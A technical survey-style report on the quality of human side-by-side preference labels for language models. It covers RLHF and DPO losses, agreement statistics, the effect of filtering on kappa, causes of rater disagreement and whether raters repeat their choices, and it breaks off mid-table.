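# Human Preference Data Quality in Side-by-Side Comparisons: Rater Disagreement, Position Bias and What Makes a Comparison Informative

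## How a side-by-side comparison becomes a training signal

Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often measure and improve them by asking people to compare answers. A rater, who may be a paid annotator or an ordinary user of a chat service, reads a prompt with two candidate answers side by side and chooses the better one. The recorded choice is a preference label. Developers use many of these labels together to rank and train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they fit a scoring model to the labels and then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

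Developers use comparisons when they have no answer key. A program can check a sum or test code, but it cannot easily verify the pace and creativity of an engaging story, an example from *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). Comparisons are also practical because people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one, as Lambert observes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method.

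In 2026, human comparisons are still used both to rank models and to train them. Arena, a public website, ranks new releases by the votes of visitors who compare anonymous models. In the week of November 16 to 22, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1527 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh with 1503, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest by the Chinese technology site IT之家. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a report on one of NVIDIA's open models, describes an RLHF stage that mixes labels from paid annotators, a subset of Arena's votes and synthetic safety data. Other developers collect no new human labels. The recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026), for example, uses an existing open reward model. Lambert notes that it is unknown how the leading companies divide the work between human and AI feedback.

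### From the prompt to the stored label

Few developers publish both their human labels and how they collected them. NVIDIA's HelpSteer series is the best-documented case, and one comparison in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) shows every step from human label to training signal.

The first step is to produce two answers to the same prompt. In the textbook procedure, both come from the model being trained, which picks its words partly at random and so gives different answers on different runs. HelpSteer3 instead took each pair from two different models, out of a pool of 17. The choice matters because a label provides information only about the kinds of answer the rater saw. Lambert reports that practitioners commonly believe the most useful pairs come from the model being trained or a closely related one, but that the evidence for this is thinly documented.

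The rater then reads the prompt and both answers and picks an option. HelpSteer2-Preference has seven options. Six indicate which response is better and by how much, from "Response 1 is much better" (stored as −3) through "slightly better" on either side (−1 or 1) to "Response 2 is much better" (3). The seventh, "Neither response is valid", is for pairs so bad that naming a winner is pointless. Wang and colleagues left out a tie option to stop raters from avoiding a choice and to make them look harder at small differences.

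Anthropic's early RLHF work used an eight-point scale, also without a midpoint. Arena, formerly LMArena, lets voters declare a tie or say that both answers are bad. A comparison tool from NVIDIA has five options, from "strongly prefer A" to "strongly prefer B" with a tie in the middle, plus buttons for "both bad" and for skipping the pair.

When raters must choose between two answers, ties are recorded as preferences. Under the HelpSteer2 guidelines, a rater who finds two answers equal in every other respect should prefer the shorter one. The guidelines also reserve "slightly better" for differences that are minor "or a matter of personal preference". A −1 in the data may therefore reflect a small defect, a personal taste or the tie-breaking rule, and the number doesn't show which.

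Strength ratings may also mean different things to different groups of annotators. HelpSteer3-Preference used the same scale with two vendors. Labels from Scale AI's annotators had two peaks, near "better" on each side, while labels from Translated's annotators, who handled the multilingual prompts, had a single peak around zero. Wang and colleagues suspect that one vendor trained its annotators to judge more boldly than the other did, but the multilingual prompts may instead have been easier, leaving smaller differences between the answers.

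HelpSteer2 had three to five annotators judge each pair independently, then combined their choices into one number by averaging the three closest to each other and rounding to the nearest whole number. For example, choices of −2, −2, −1 and 1 lose the outlying 1 and average −1.67, which rounds to −2, meaning that Response 1 is better. If even the three closest choices spanned more than two points, as with −3, −1, 2 and 3, HelpSteer2 discarded the pair. This removed 10% of the pairs. It also excluded pairs that rounded to zero from training, which removed 22% of the rest, including some with a clear majority, since −1, −1 and 1 average −0.33. Together, the two rules removed about three pairs in ten. The 7,118 remaining pairs are mostly ones on which the annotators more or less agreed.

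For most training, the last step discards the strength too. What reaches the model is one prompt, one chosen answer and one rejected answer.

### Paid annotators and voting users

HelpSteer's annotators follow a written standard that ranks instruction-following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity, with higher items outweighing lower ones. They may search the internet to check facts. For HelpSteer3-Preference, they had to justify each choice in a sentence or two and could not use language models. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. Specialists needed a relevant degree for science questions, work experience for code, or fluency for other languages. This kind of annotation is expensive, and Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as a small one. The data arrives over about six weeks, and much of the early data is thrown away.

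How annotators are selected affects the labels they produce. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) recounts that when OpenAI hired annotators for InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, agreeing with the researchers' judgments less than 75% of the time counted against a candidate. Annotators chosen this way will agree with each other more than members of the public would, partly because they were selected for sharing the researchers' preferences.

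Arena's voters have no such standard. They type their own prompts, see two answers from unnamed models and vote. The models' names appear afterwards, and Arena's *FAQ* states that only votes cast before the reveal count towards the rankings. Anyone may vote as often as they like. Under Arena's policy in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear on the leaderboard. Arena also shares conversation data from tests of unreleased models with the companies that made them.

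The voter knows what the prompt was for, while the annotator has to guess. But nobody checks whether the voter read both answers or verified any facts, and a person who wrote the prompt may reward an answer for agreeing with them. Lambert credits John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, with asking whether prompt authors should label the answers at all because of this risk. Developers nonetheless pool the two kinds of label in one training set, as the Nemotron-Cascade 2 recipe does, so a label in that set can mean either that an answer was better by the guidelines or that the voter preferred it.

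### The Bradley-Terry model and the two losses

To get from choices to scores, most methods use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every answer a score r and makes the chance that A beats B depend only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that A will win about 73 comparisons in 100. Scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would give the same prediction. As Lambert points out, adding a constant to every score leaves the predictions unchanged, so a score has no meaning by itself.

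Arena fits this model to its votes, with one score for each language model instead of one for each answer. It publishes the scores on a scale like that of chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. The 24-point gap between Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 means the higher-scoring model has a 53% chance of winning when the voter picks a winner. Near the top of the table, small biases in how people vote are about as large as the differences between scores.

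A reward model applies the same idea to single answers. Developers take a language model and attach a small output layer that produces one number, r(x, y), for an answer y to a prompt x. For a pair with chosen answer y_c and rejected answer y_r, training tries to reduce the loss

L = −log σ(m), with m = r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)

The margin m is how far the model being trained currently rates the chosen answer above the other. A margin of 1 gives a loss of 0.31. If the rater had chosen the other answer, the margin would be −1 and the loss would be 1.31.

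This loss does not use the strength of a preference. Wang and colleagues tried two ways of adding it. One subtracts the strength (1, 2 or 3) from the margin, so that a "much better" answer must lead by more. The other multiplies the whole loss by the strength. On RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model prefers the better of two answers, the plain loss and the subtracting version both scored 91.5, and the multiplying version scored 92.7. The gain is small and comes from a single dataset, but it suggests that the strength steps carry some information even though they are imprecise.

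Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, begin from the usual aim of RLHF, which is to raise the expected score of the answers without straying far from a reference model, normally the language model as it stood before preference training. A constant β sets the price of straying. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the language model gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) for the reference model's probability. The best solution multiplies π_ref(y|x) by e^(r(x, y)/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the score gives

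r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is the rescaling term, a sum over every possible answer, and far too costly to compute. It depends on the prompt alone, however, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The loss is again −log σ(m), now with

m = β log [π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x)] − β log [π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x)]

In a reward model, the margin is the gap between the two answers' scores. In DPO, it measures how much the language model has shifted probability towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one since training began, so it starts at zero for every pair. With β at 0.1, a model that has doubled the probability of the chosen answer and halved that of the rejected one has a margin of only 0.14.

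Some recent recipes replace the single-score reward model with a generative one, which writes out its reasoning about both answers before scoring and ranking them. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes one trained on HelpSteer3 and Arena labels, and cites several studies in which generative reward models generalise better than Bradley-Terry ones. The training target is still the human choice, so it still contains any labelling errors.

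### Measuring agreement

The simplest check on labels is to give the same pairs to two raters. The agreement rate is the share of pairs on which they choose the same answer. It can flatter, because two people who choose without reading will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement rate, and p_e is the rate to expect if each rater kept their overall habits but chose independently of the other. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. Suppose two raters judge 100 pairs in which A always comes from a new model and B from an old one:

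| | Rater 2 chooses A | Rater 2 chooses B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 chooses A | 75 | 10 | 85 |
| Rater 1 chooses B | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

They agree on 80 pairs. But each chooses A 85% of the time, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745, and κ is (0.80 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.22. If each rater had chosen A half the time, the same 80% agreement would have given a κ of 0.60. Careful raters could still produce a κ as low as 0.22, because the new model may really be better on most prompts, which leaves few pairs where agreement could be evidence of more than a shared preference for it.

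For scales with strength steps, researchers often use quadratic-weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of the distance between the choices, so choices three steps apart count nine times as much as choices one step apart. A reported kappa also depends on whether the data was filtered first. HelpSteer2-Preference reports a weighted kappa of 0.489 for the raw choices and 0.878 after the filtering described above.

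### What the label is supposed to measure

Bradley-Terry scores assume that each answer has one underlying quality, that all raters perceive the same quality, and that a label is a noisy reading of which answer has more of it. If so, disagreement is error, and more labels will average it away. In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) break this into three assumptions: that each person has a preference between the answers, that the task captures it, and that aggregation recovers the true signal when people disagree. They accept this as a fair approximation when raters share an understanding of what they are judging, hold stable views and use an interface that does not distort those views.

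A comparison can fail as a training signal because raters differ. One may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive, and collecting more labels will not resolve that disagreement. The same rater might also choose differently next week, and presentation, such as the order or length of the answers, can sway the choice. Preferences may not even fit on a single scale, because no set of scores can reproduce a cycle. Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* that preferences over complex things can form such cycles, with A over B, B over C and C over A.

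These failures can look identical in the data. Suppose 70 out of 100 labels favour answer A. Perhaps 70% of raters would always choose A and the rest would always choose B. Perhaps every rater wavers and chooses A seven times in ten. Or perhaps nobody has a preference, everyone picks the answer on the left, and A was on the left 70 times. Bradley-Terry gives the same score difference, about 0.85, in each case. To tell them apart, a researcher has to have different people judge the same pair, ask the same person again, and swap the positions of the two answers.

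## How often raters disagree with one another, and why

When two people judge the same pair of answers to a general prompt, they usually agree on the better one 60% to 80% of the time, compared with 50% if they guessed. On matters of taste, such as creative writing, agreement can fall nearly to 50%. But researchers measure agreement in different ways, and developers sometimes calculate it after removing the raters who disagreed most or the pairs with the most disagreement.

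It is harder to establish why raters disagree than how often they do. Two raters may want different things from an answer, or one may have missed an error. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that a rater may also have no settled preference and choose only because the task requires it.

### Early figures

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes one of the first RLHF experiments on language models, in which people compared four answers at a time. Researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, but with their paid raters only 38% or 46% of the time, depending on the task. Two people guessing at random would agree 25% of the time with four answers and 50% with two. Corrected for chance in the same way as Cohen's kappa, 60% agreement is therefore 0.47 with four answers but 0.20 with two.

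In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI's raters compared pairs of summaries and agreed with each other on 72% of the training comparisons. OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, which suggests that skill and effort were not the main limit on the raters' agreement. Some of the disagreement was noise, because taking the majority choice of three raters increased agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Agreement also varied from about 65% to about 85% depending on the difficulty of the pair and the proficiency of the rater, and was lowest for the least proficient raters on the hardest pairs.

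*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, reports that the raters who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, which OpenAI had not screened, agreed 77.3% of the time. Screening should have made the first group agree more often than the second, so the second group may have judged easier pairs.

For HH-RLHF, Anthropic's early dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers on about 320 pairs. This figure doesn't show how often the crowdworkers agreed with one another. Anthropic had chosen them for the quality of their writing and let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The researchers also suspected that the pairs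 were a poor sample, because their preference model was several points less accurate on them than on the full test set.

### Agreement in recent datasets

MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs, has four judgments of each pair. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), which uses the data to train reward models, two come from experts with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers. Raters may declare a tie, and do so in about 26% of judgments.

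Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, calculated a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. They classed a pair as diverging if raters disagreed about which answer was better, unless every rater either declared a tie or had only a slight preference. About 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2 diverged.

These figures do not show that HelpSteer2 had better raters, because the number of raters alone changes the share of pairs that diverge. If each rater independently has an 80% chance of choosing answer A, two raters will split on 32% of pairs, three on 48% and four on 59%. The two datasets also recorded different things. MultiPref's raters compared the answers directly, while for HelpSteer2, Zhang and colleagues inferred each rater's preference from the difference between the helpfulness scores that the rater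 gave the two answers. A rater who gave both answers a 3 counts as having no preference, even if a direct question would have revealed one.

The order reverses for strong disagreements, where some raters significantly preferred one answer and others significantly preferred the other. These make up 11% of pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2. Most of the pairs on which MultiPref's raters diverged therefore had only a mild preference on at least one side.

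Smaller studies cover narrower questions. *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) had three PhD students judge 300 pairs of answers to Chinese prompts based on university subjects. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports how often people agreed on which of two arguments was more persuasive. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people compared pieces of creative writing. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) had five raters each judge the same 120 pairs. Several of these studies use Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and has the same scale as kappa but works for any number of raters.

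| What the raters judged | Raters | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Answers on university subjects (Jin and colleagues) | 3, ties allowed | 77% to 80% between any two raters |
| General answers (*Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*) | 5, ties allowed | alpha 0.47 |
| HelpSteer2 (Zhang and colleagues) | 3 to 5 per pair, preferences inferred from scores | weighted kappa 0.389 |
| MultiPref (Zhang and colleagues) | 4 per pair, ties allowed | weighted kappa 0.268 |
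| Persuasiveness of arguments (*STATe-of-Thoughts*) | People who passed two attention checks | 56%, alpha 0.118 |
| Creative writing (*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*) | 7 | just above 50%, alpha 0.070 |

Raters agree less the more a question depends on taste rather than knowledge. The studies also differ in their raters, scales and answers, so the table can't show how much of the drop comes from the kind of question. But carelessness is unlikely to explain the low agreement on persuasiveness, since those raters had passed attention checks.

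Allowing ties also affects how often raters disagree. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, 63% of the disagreements were between a tie and a definite choice. When two raters both picked a side, they agreed well, with kappas from 0.59 to 0.83. The raters therefore disagreed more often about whether the difference between two answers mattered than about which answer was better. A forced choice hides this distinction. The figures also make the raters look more consistent because they exclude a sixth rater, whom the researchers dropped for agreeing with the others less than they agreed among themselves.

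Language models agree with one another more than people do. The six models Jin and colleagues tested gave the same judgment on roughly 90% to 96% of pairs. This agreement is not evidence of accuracy, since models with similar training may share biases.

### How filtering raises agreement

Filtering raised the weighted kappa of HelpSteer2-Preference from 0.489 to 0.878. Wang and colleagues report that keeping the three closest choices for each pair and dropping pairs with a wide spread raised it to 0.843. Removing pairs whose preference rounded to zero added the rest.

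Most of this rise follows from the procedure itself. Kappa measures how close the choices are, so it has to rise when only close choices remain. An extreme case shows how strong the effect is. Quadratic-weighted kappa is

κ = 1 − (average squared distance between two raters' choices) / (average squared distance expected by chance)

If three raters ignore the answers and each picks one of the six strength options, from −3 to 3, at random, their kappa is zero. Of the 216 equally likely combinations of choices, 60 have a spread of two points or less. If only those 60 are kept, the average squared distance between two raters' choices is 1.47, compared with 8.6 for two choices drawn independently from the same 60 combinations. Kappa is then 1 − 1.47/8.6, or 0.83. Removing the six combinations whose average rounds to zero increases it to 0.86. These values are close to the published figures of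 0.843 and 0.878, even though the raters ignored the answers.

The raw kappa and the small share of pairs that the filter removed show that HelpSteer2's raters were far from random. The filter's rule on spread removed 10% of the real pairs, but would have removed 72% if three raters had scored each pair at random. This comparison makes the real data look somewhat better than it is, because some pairs had four or five raters and the filter could keep the three closest ratings.

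The same caution applies to HelpSteer3-Preference. Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.890 after removing outlying choices and comparisons on which raters' choices varied widely. They credit careful recruitment and quality control as well as the filtering, but it is impossible to tell from this figure alone how much each contributed.

Agreement on the original HelpSteer2 scores rose in a similar way. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) report an initial kappa of 0.465 for helpfulness. It rose to 0.706 after they clarified the guidelines for difficult cases, kept the three closest scores and removed raters who consistently disagreed with others, and then to 0.791 after they dropped answers with widely spread scores. Clearer guidelines can produce a real improvement, but the other steps select for agreement, and by the end the team and its vendor had excluded about half of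 all annotations. The kappa for coherence, which raters also scored, ended at only 0.428. Nearly all the answers were coherent, averaging 3.64 out of 4, which left little variation for raters to agree about.

A filter of this kind removes both contested pairs and mistakes. Wang and colleagues say in HelpSteer3-Preference that a wide spread suggests either that the task is too subjective or that some raters missed something important. Finding out which explanation is more common requires the individual judgments from before filtering.

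### What raters disagree about

Zhang and colleagues read diverging pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and sorted the likely causes of disagreement into ten categories. One pair can have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100. The table omits two categories, which concern refusals based on safety or on the model's abilities.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
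| Underspecified prompt | A user wants the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer describes the server in prose, and the other shows a command prompt. | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | On whether gold or silver makes a better gift, one answer has 356 words and the other 53. | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Two answers compare styles of Chinese hot pot, one in a numbered list and the other under headings. | 20% | 32% |
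| Aesthetic taste | Two answers give a recipe for refried beans in the style of the nonsense poem "Jabberwocky". | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | Two answers explain Schrödinger's cat, with different amounts of quantum mechanics. | 10% | 10% |
| One answer complies and the other refuses | The prompt is about designing a video game in which players overthrow the US government. | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse or object, in different ways | The prompt assumes that Latinos are privileged. | 20% | 0% |
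| Errors in an answer | For a problem about generators of a group of integers, one answer offers the Sieve of Eratosthenes, a method for finding prime numbers. | 14% | 24% |

The kinds of disagreement depend on the prompts. MultiPref includes some prompts that people wrote to provoke harmful answers, which helps explain why disagreements over two refusals are common there and absent from the HelpSteer2 sample.

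From this analysis, Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than rater error. They estimate that factors such as length, complexity and unclear prompts influence more than 75% of the disagreement. If they are right, most diverging pairs are contested pairs, which more labels cannot settle.

The evidence for these conclusions is limited. Zhang and colleagues developed the categories on 100 diverging pairs from each dataset, and with a sample that small, a figure such as 24% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. Three of the researchers, who had designed the categories, then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset to see whether they would assign the same causes. They often disagreed, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. Those kappas count two coders as agreeing only if they list exactly the same causes, but agreement was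 only slightly higher, at 0.68 and 0.62, on a measure that gives partial credit.

The categories also don't cover rater carelessness. "Errors" refers to faults in the answers, such as invented facts, not raters' mistakes. If someone clicks the wrong button on a pair where one answer is much longer, a coder looking for a cause will probably attribute the disagreement to verbosity. Zhang and colleagues also coded only diverging pairs, so they had no comparison group, and differences in length may be just as common in pairs on which everyone agrees. The 38% for verbosity in MultiPref shows that many diverging pairs differ noticeably in length, but not that length caused the disagreement.

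Their definition of a diverging pair also excludes pairs where all the raters had only slight preferences, since raters are most likely to choose randomly on those. The 75% therefore applies only to the clearer disagreements.

Results from *Safe RLHF* (2023) make it more plausible that differing preferences cause much of the disagreement between raters. Crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall judgment. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. Carelessness would have affected the separate judgments too, so part of the original disagreement probably came from how raters weighed helpfulness against safety. But agreement rose by only about five to seven percentage points, and raters still disagreed on about a third of comparisons when judging a single quality.

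In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, raters compared pieces of creative writing on several qualities as well as overall. One rater preferred the reasoning models' text 70% to 80% of the time on most qualities, while another preferred it only 36.7% of the time overall. For six of the seven raters, choices on at least one quality agreed well with their overall choices (kappas between 0.47 and 0.83), but some gave more weight to narrative clarity and others to emotional immediacy. This looks like a difference in taste, but the evidence is not conclusive, because raters who have already chosen a favourite may also rate it higher on everything else, which would produce the same agreement.

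### What 25 raters per pair show

Three raters' votes on a single pair are weak evidence of what the wider population prefers. If the population is evenly divided between the two answers, three raters will be unanimous one time in four, so such a pair can look like a clear win in the dataset.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 independent judgments on each of 500 pairs of answers, with ten pairs for each of 50 open-ended prompts (prompts with many acceptable answers). With 25 raters, the estimated share who prefer a given answer has a standard error of at most 10 percentage points. That is small enough to distinguish an even split from a large majority, but not from a 60% majority.

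To summarise the judgments, Jiang and colleagues calculated the Shannon entropy of each pair:

H = −Σ q_i log q_i

Here q_i is the share of raters who chose option i. Entropy is zero when everyone chooses the same option and highest when all options are equally popular. Most pairs had entropies towards the high end, and on some, raters were split almost evenly across all the options.

Entropy can be high even when all raters prefer the same answer. The scale included strong and weak preferences, so if half the raters strongly preferred A and half weakly preferred A, entropy would be well above zero. The main finding of *Artificial Hivemind* is that different models produce strikingly similar answers to open-ended prompts, so some of the spread may come from raters who saw little difference between the two answers rather than from differing tastes. Jiang and colleagues selected prompts without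 a single right answer, so their results are a guide to disagreement on open-ended requests, not on questions of fact or code.

### How raters read the answers

A label shows which response a rater chose but not how they decided. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) recorded how people read 1,000 pairs from the helpful portion of HH-RLHF while judging them. The researchers blurred the text so that people had to move the mouse over it to read, and logged which words each person revealed and for how long. Three people from a pool of 300 judged each pair. Their alpha was 0.25, which is equivalent to two raters agreeing on about five pairs in eight if raters choose both sides equally often.

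Many people did not read to the end. They skipped more words in the answer they rejected (about 22 on average) than in the one they chose (about 16), and most of the skipped words were near the end. The answers were short, averaging under 150 words, so skipping may be a bigger problem with the longer answers that current models write. It also makes agreement weaker evidence that raters chose the better answer, because two raters who both stop before a mistake in the last paragraph may agree on the worse one.

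Raters reread text in 54% of the comparisons. They reread the answer they chose more often than the one they rejected (38.4% against 25.4%), perhaps as a last check. Raters who agreed with each other reread more often, while those who disagreed switched more often between the two answers and read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315.

These patterns suggest that disagreement is more common when raters hesitate. Raters who disagreed covered about the same share of the words as those who agreed (57% and 58%), so skimming does not seem to explain the disagreement. Raters may have hesitated because the answers were close in quality, because they had no settled preference, or because each answer was better in a different way. The differences are small, though, and reading through a blurred screen is slower and less natural than ordinary reading.

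### Answers, raters or the form of the question

If some pairs are inherently hard to judge, raters should disagree on the same ones however the question is asked. To test this, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had the same 33 computer science students judge the same material in two ways. The material was 720 pairs from HH-RLHF, half from the helpful portion and half from the harmless one. In one task, the students scored single answers from 1 to 5. In the other, they compared two answers side by side and could say that neither was better. They did the tasks at different times, with the items in a different order, and two students judged each item. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

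Side-by-side comparison did not produce much more agreement overall. Two students made the same choice on 59% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.40. When Dsouza and Kovatchev inferred the choice from the separate scores instead, agreement was 54% and kappa 0.38. These percentages look low partly because there were three possible outcomes. Given how often the students chose A, B and neither in the comparison task, they would agree by chance on about 36% of pairs. If "neither" counts as compatible with either choice, agreement in the comparison task rises to 81%. Filtering had a large effect, as in HelpSteer2. Removing the pairs on which the two students were furthest apart raised kappa for the choice in the comparison task from 0.40 to 0.64.

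The two tasks did differ in which items the students disagreed on. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if its two judgments were at least three points apart. The overlap between the ambiguous items in the two tasks was only 0.25, where 1 means identical sets, and the correlation between the amounts of disagreement in the two tasks was 0.2. They conclude that difficulty depends more on the design of the task than on the individual items. This is a problem for any filter that treats disagreement as a fixed property of a pair, since it might have removed different pairs if the raters had been asked a different question.

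The study is less informative about the effect of choosing different raters, because Dsouza and Kovatchev tested this by replacing the people with language models. That gives little evidence of how another group of people would judge the same pairs. A student's direct choice matched the choice implied by their own scores, whether given earlier or later, on only 60% of pairs, barely more often than two different students matched within the comparison task. The change of format may have caused this low overlap, or the students may have judged many pairs differently the second time even with the same question. Telling these explanations apart would require the same students to repeat the same task.

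## Whether the same rater would choose the same answer again

A rater who wavers between two answers will sometimes contradict their earlier choice, and will disagree just as often with a second rater who has the same chance of picking each answer. This limits how often raters can agree, even when they want the same things.

When 70 out of 100 labels favour answer A, two different raters will make the same choice 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). This holds whether 70% of raters firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer the other answer, or every rater has a 70% chance of choosing A. If the same people judge the pair again, raters with firm preferences will all repeat their choice, while raters who waver will repeat theirs only 58% of the time.

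More generally, let q be the chance that a particular rater chooses A on any one occasion, and assume that raters don't remember their earlier choices. Averaged over raters,

agreement with oneself = agreement with another rater + 2 Var(q)

Var(q) is the variance of q across raters. It is zero if all raters lean the same way to the same degree, and largest if half always choose one answer and half always choose the other. The gap between the two agreement rates therefore measures the size of lasting differences between raters. Measuring this gap requires repeated items, which Ghafouri and colleagues note that preference datasets typically lack.

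### A repeat after three days

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, an October 2026 study of chatbots that remember their users, includes a small repeat test. Participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. The same model wrote both answers, one with access to personal details about the participant and one without. Participants could rate either answer "much better" or "slightly better", or rate the two "about the same". Ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again three days later, with their earlier choices hidden.

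| First choice | Preferred the same answer again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

A rater who picks their usual answer four times in five would repeat a choice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Different raters agree at a similar rate in many datasets, but this study can't show whether people disagree with each other more than with themselves. Its participants judged answers to their own questions, and nobody else judged the same pairs, so the study lacks the rate of agreement between raters, which is one of the two rates in the formula.

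The sample is also very small. Even if the 75 comparisons were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the overall rate would run from about 57% to 78%, and with only ten people the real uncertainty is greater. If strength of preference made no difference, a gap as large as the one between "much better" and "slightly better" would still appear by chance about one time in six. The researchers nonetheless relied on this gap when they restricted their reward-model experiments to "much better" labels, which left 291 of the 673 definite preferences.

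Participants who didn't return to their original side had not always switched to the other one, because they could also choose "about the same". Someone clicking the five options at random would return to the original side 40% of the time, so even the "slightly better" choices, at 58.6%, were 18.6 percentage points above chance.

Choices on ordinary pairs could be less stable than these. For each participant, a language model had ranked 100 candidate pairs and kept the 15 with the largest differences due to the personal details. Large differences should make a choice easier to repeat. Some participants may also have remembered the answers. But personal details can seem helpful one day and intrusive another, which would make choices on these pairs unusually unstable.

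### Repeated choices outside AI

Larger repeat studies have used a different kind of comparison. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The larger of their two experiments has results for 52 people, who saw six repeated pairs twice per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The researchers varied which patient appeared on the left, so a habit of picking one side would show up as inconsistency.

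On three easy pairs, where more than 99% of all choices favoured the same patient, people made their usual choice at least 99% of the time. On three contested pairs, where 53% to 72% of choices favoured the same patient, they made their usual choice 86% to 88% of the time. These figures are not directly comparable with the 68% above, which measures how often two choices matched. On that measure, two choices by one person on a contested pair would match roughly 80% of the time, while choices by two different people would match only 50% to 60% of the time. Much of the disagreement therefore came from lasting differences between people.

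Haste does not explain why participants changed their answers. On each contested pair, they took longer when they departed from their usual choice (a median of 8 seconds, compared with 6). After every choice, a window named the selected patient and asked for confirmation. Participants went back in fewer than 2% of cases, which suggests that they rarely clicked on the wrong patient. They were least consistent when their other choices implied that they valued the two patients about equally.

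Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people over three to five sessions. Participants who passed every attention check still departed from their usual choice about 6% to 20% of the time on average, and did so more often when a pair involved more trade-offs between the patients.

Some of the change may have been a real change of mind. Keswani and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session and found that some people came to rely on fewer facts about the patients. These participants may have grown tired and stopped weighing everything, which would make their earlier choices the better guide to their preferences, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, which would make their later choices the better guide. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell which happened from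 choices alone and also need people's reasons.

The kidney results show that attentive people sometimes change their choices when a decision is close, but not how often raters do so when comparing AI answers. A kidney comparison lists a handful of facts about each patient, while a comparison of AI answers can involve hundreds of words that a rater may not finish reading.

Overall preferences can be stable even when individual raters change their answers. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark for advertising in chatbot answers, has people compare two ways of placing an advertisement. The researchers repeatedly split the judgments into random halves and estimated the overall preferences from each half. The reliability was 0.975 for labelled advertisements and 0.966 for unlabelled ones. This is good evidence that the overall ranking would be the same with more raters of the same kind. It doesn't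 show whether any one rater would repeat a choice, and it can't reveal a bias that most raters share, because that bias would appear in both halves.

### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that when a rater changes their response, researchers should ask whether the rater had a preference to measure at all. They draw on survey research from the 1960s, in which many people gave nearly unrelated answers to the same policy question a few months apart, and on experiments in which people chose differently when told of a "90% survival rate" rather than a "10% mortality rate". They derive four categories from this work.

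| Category | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
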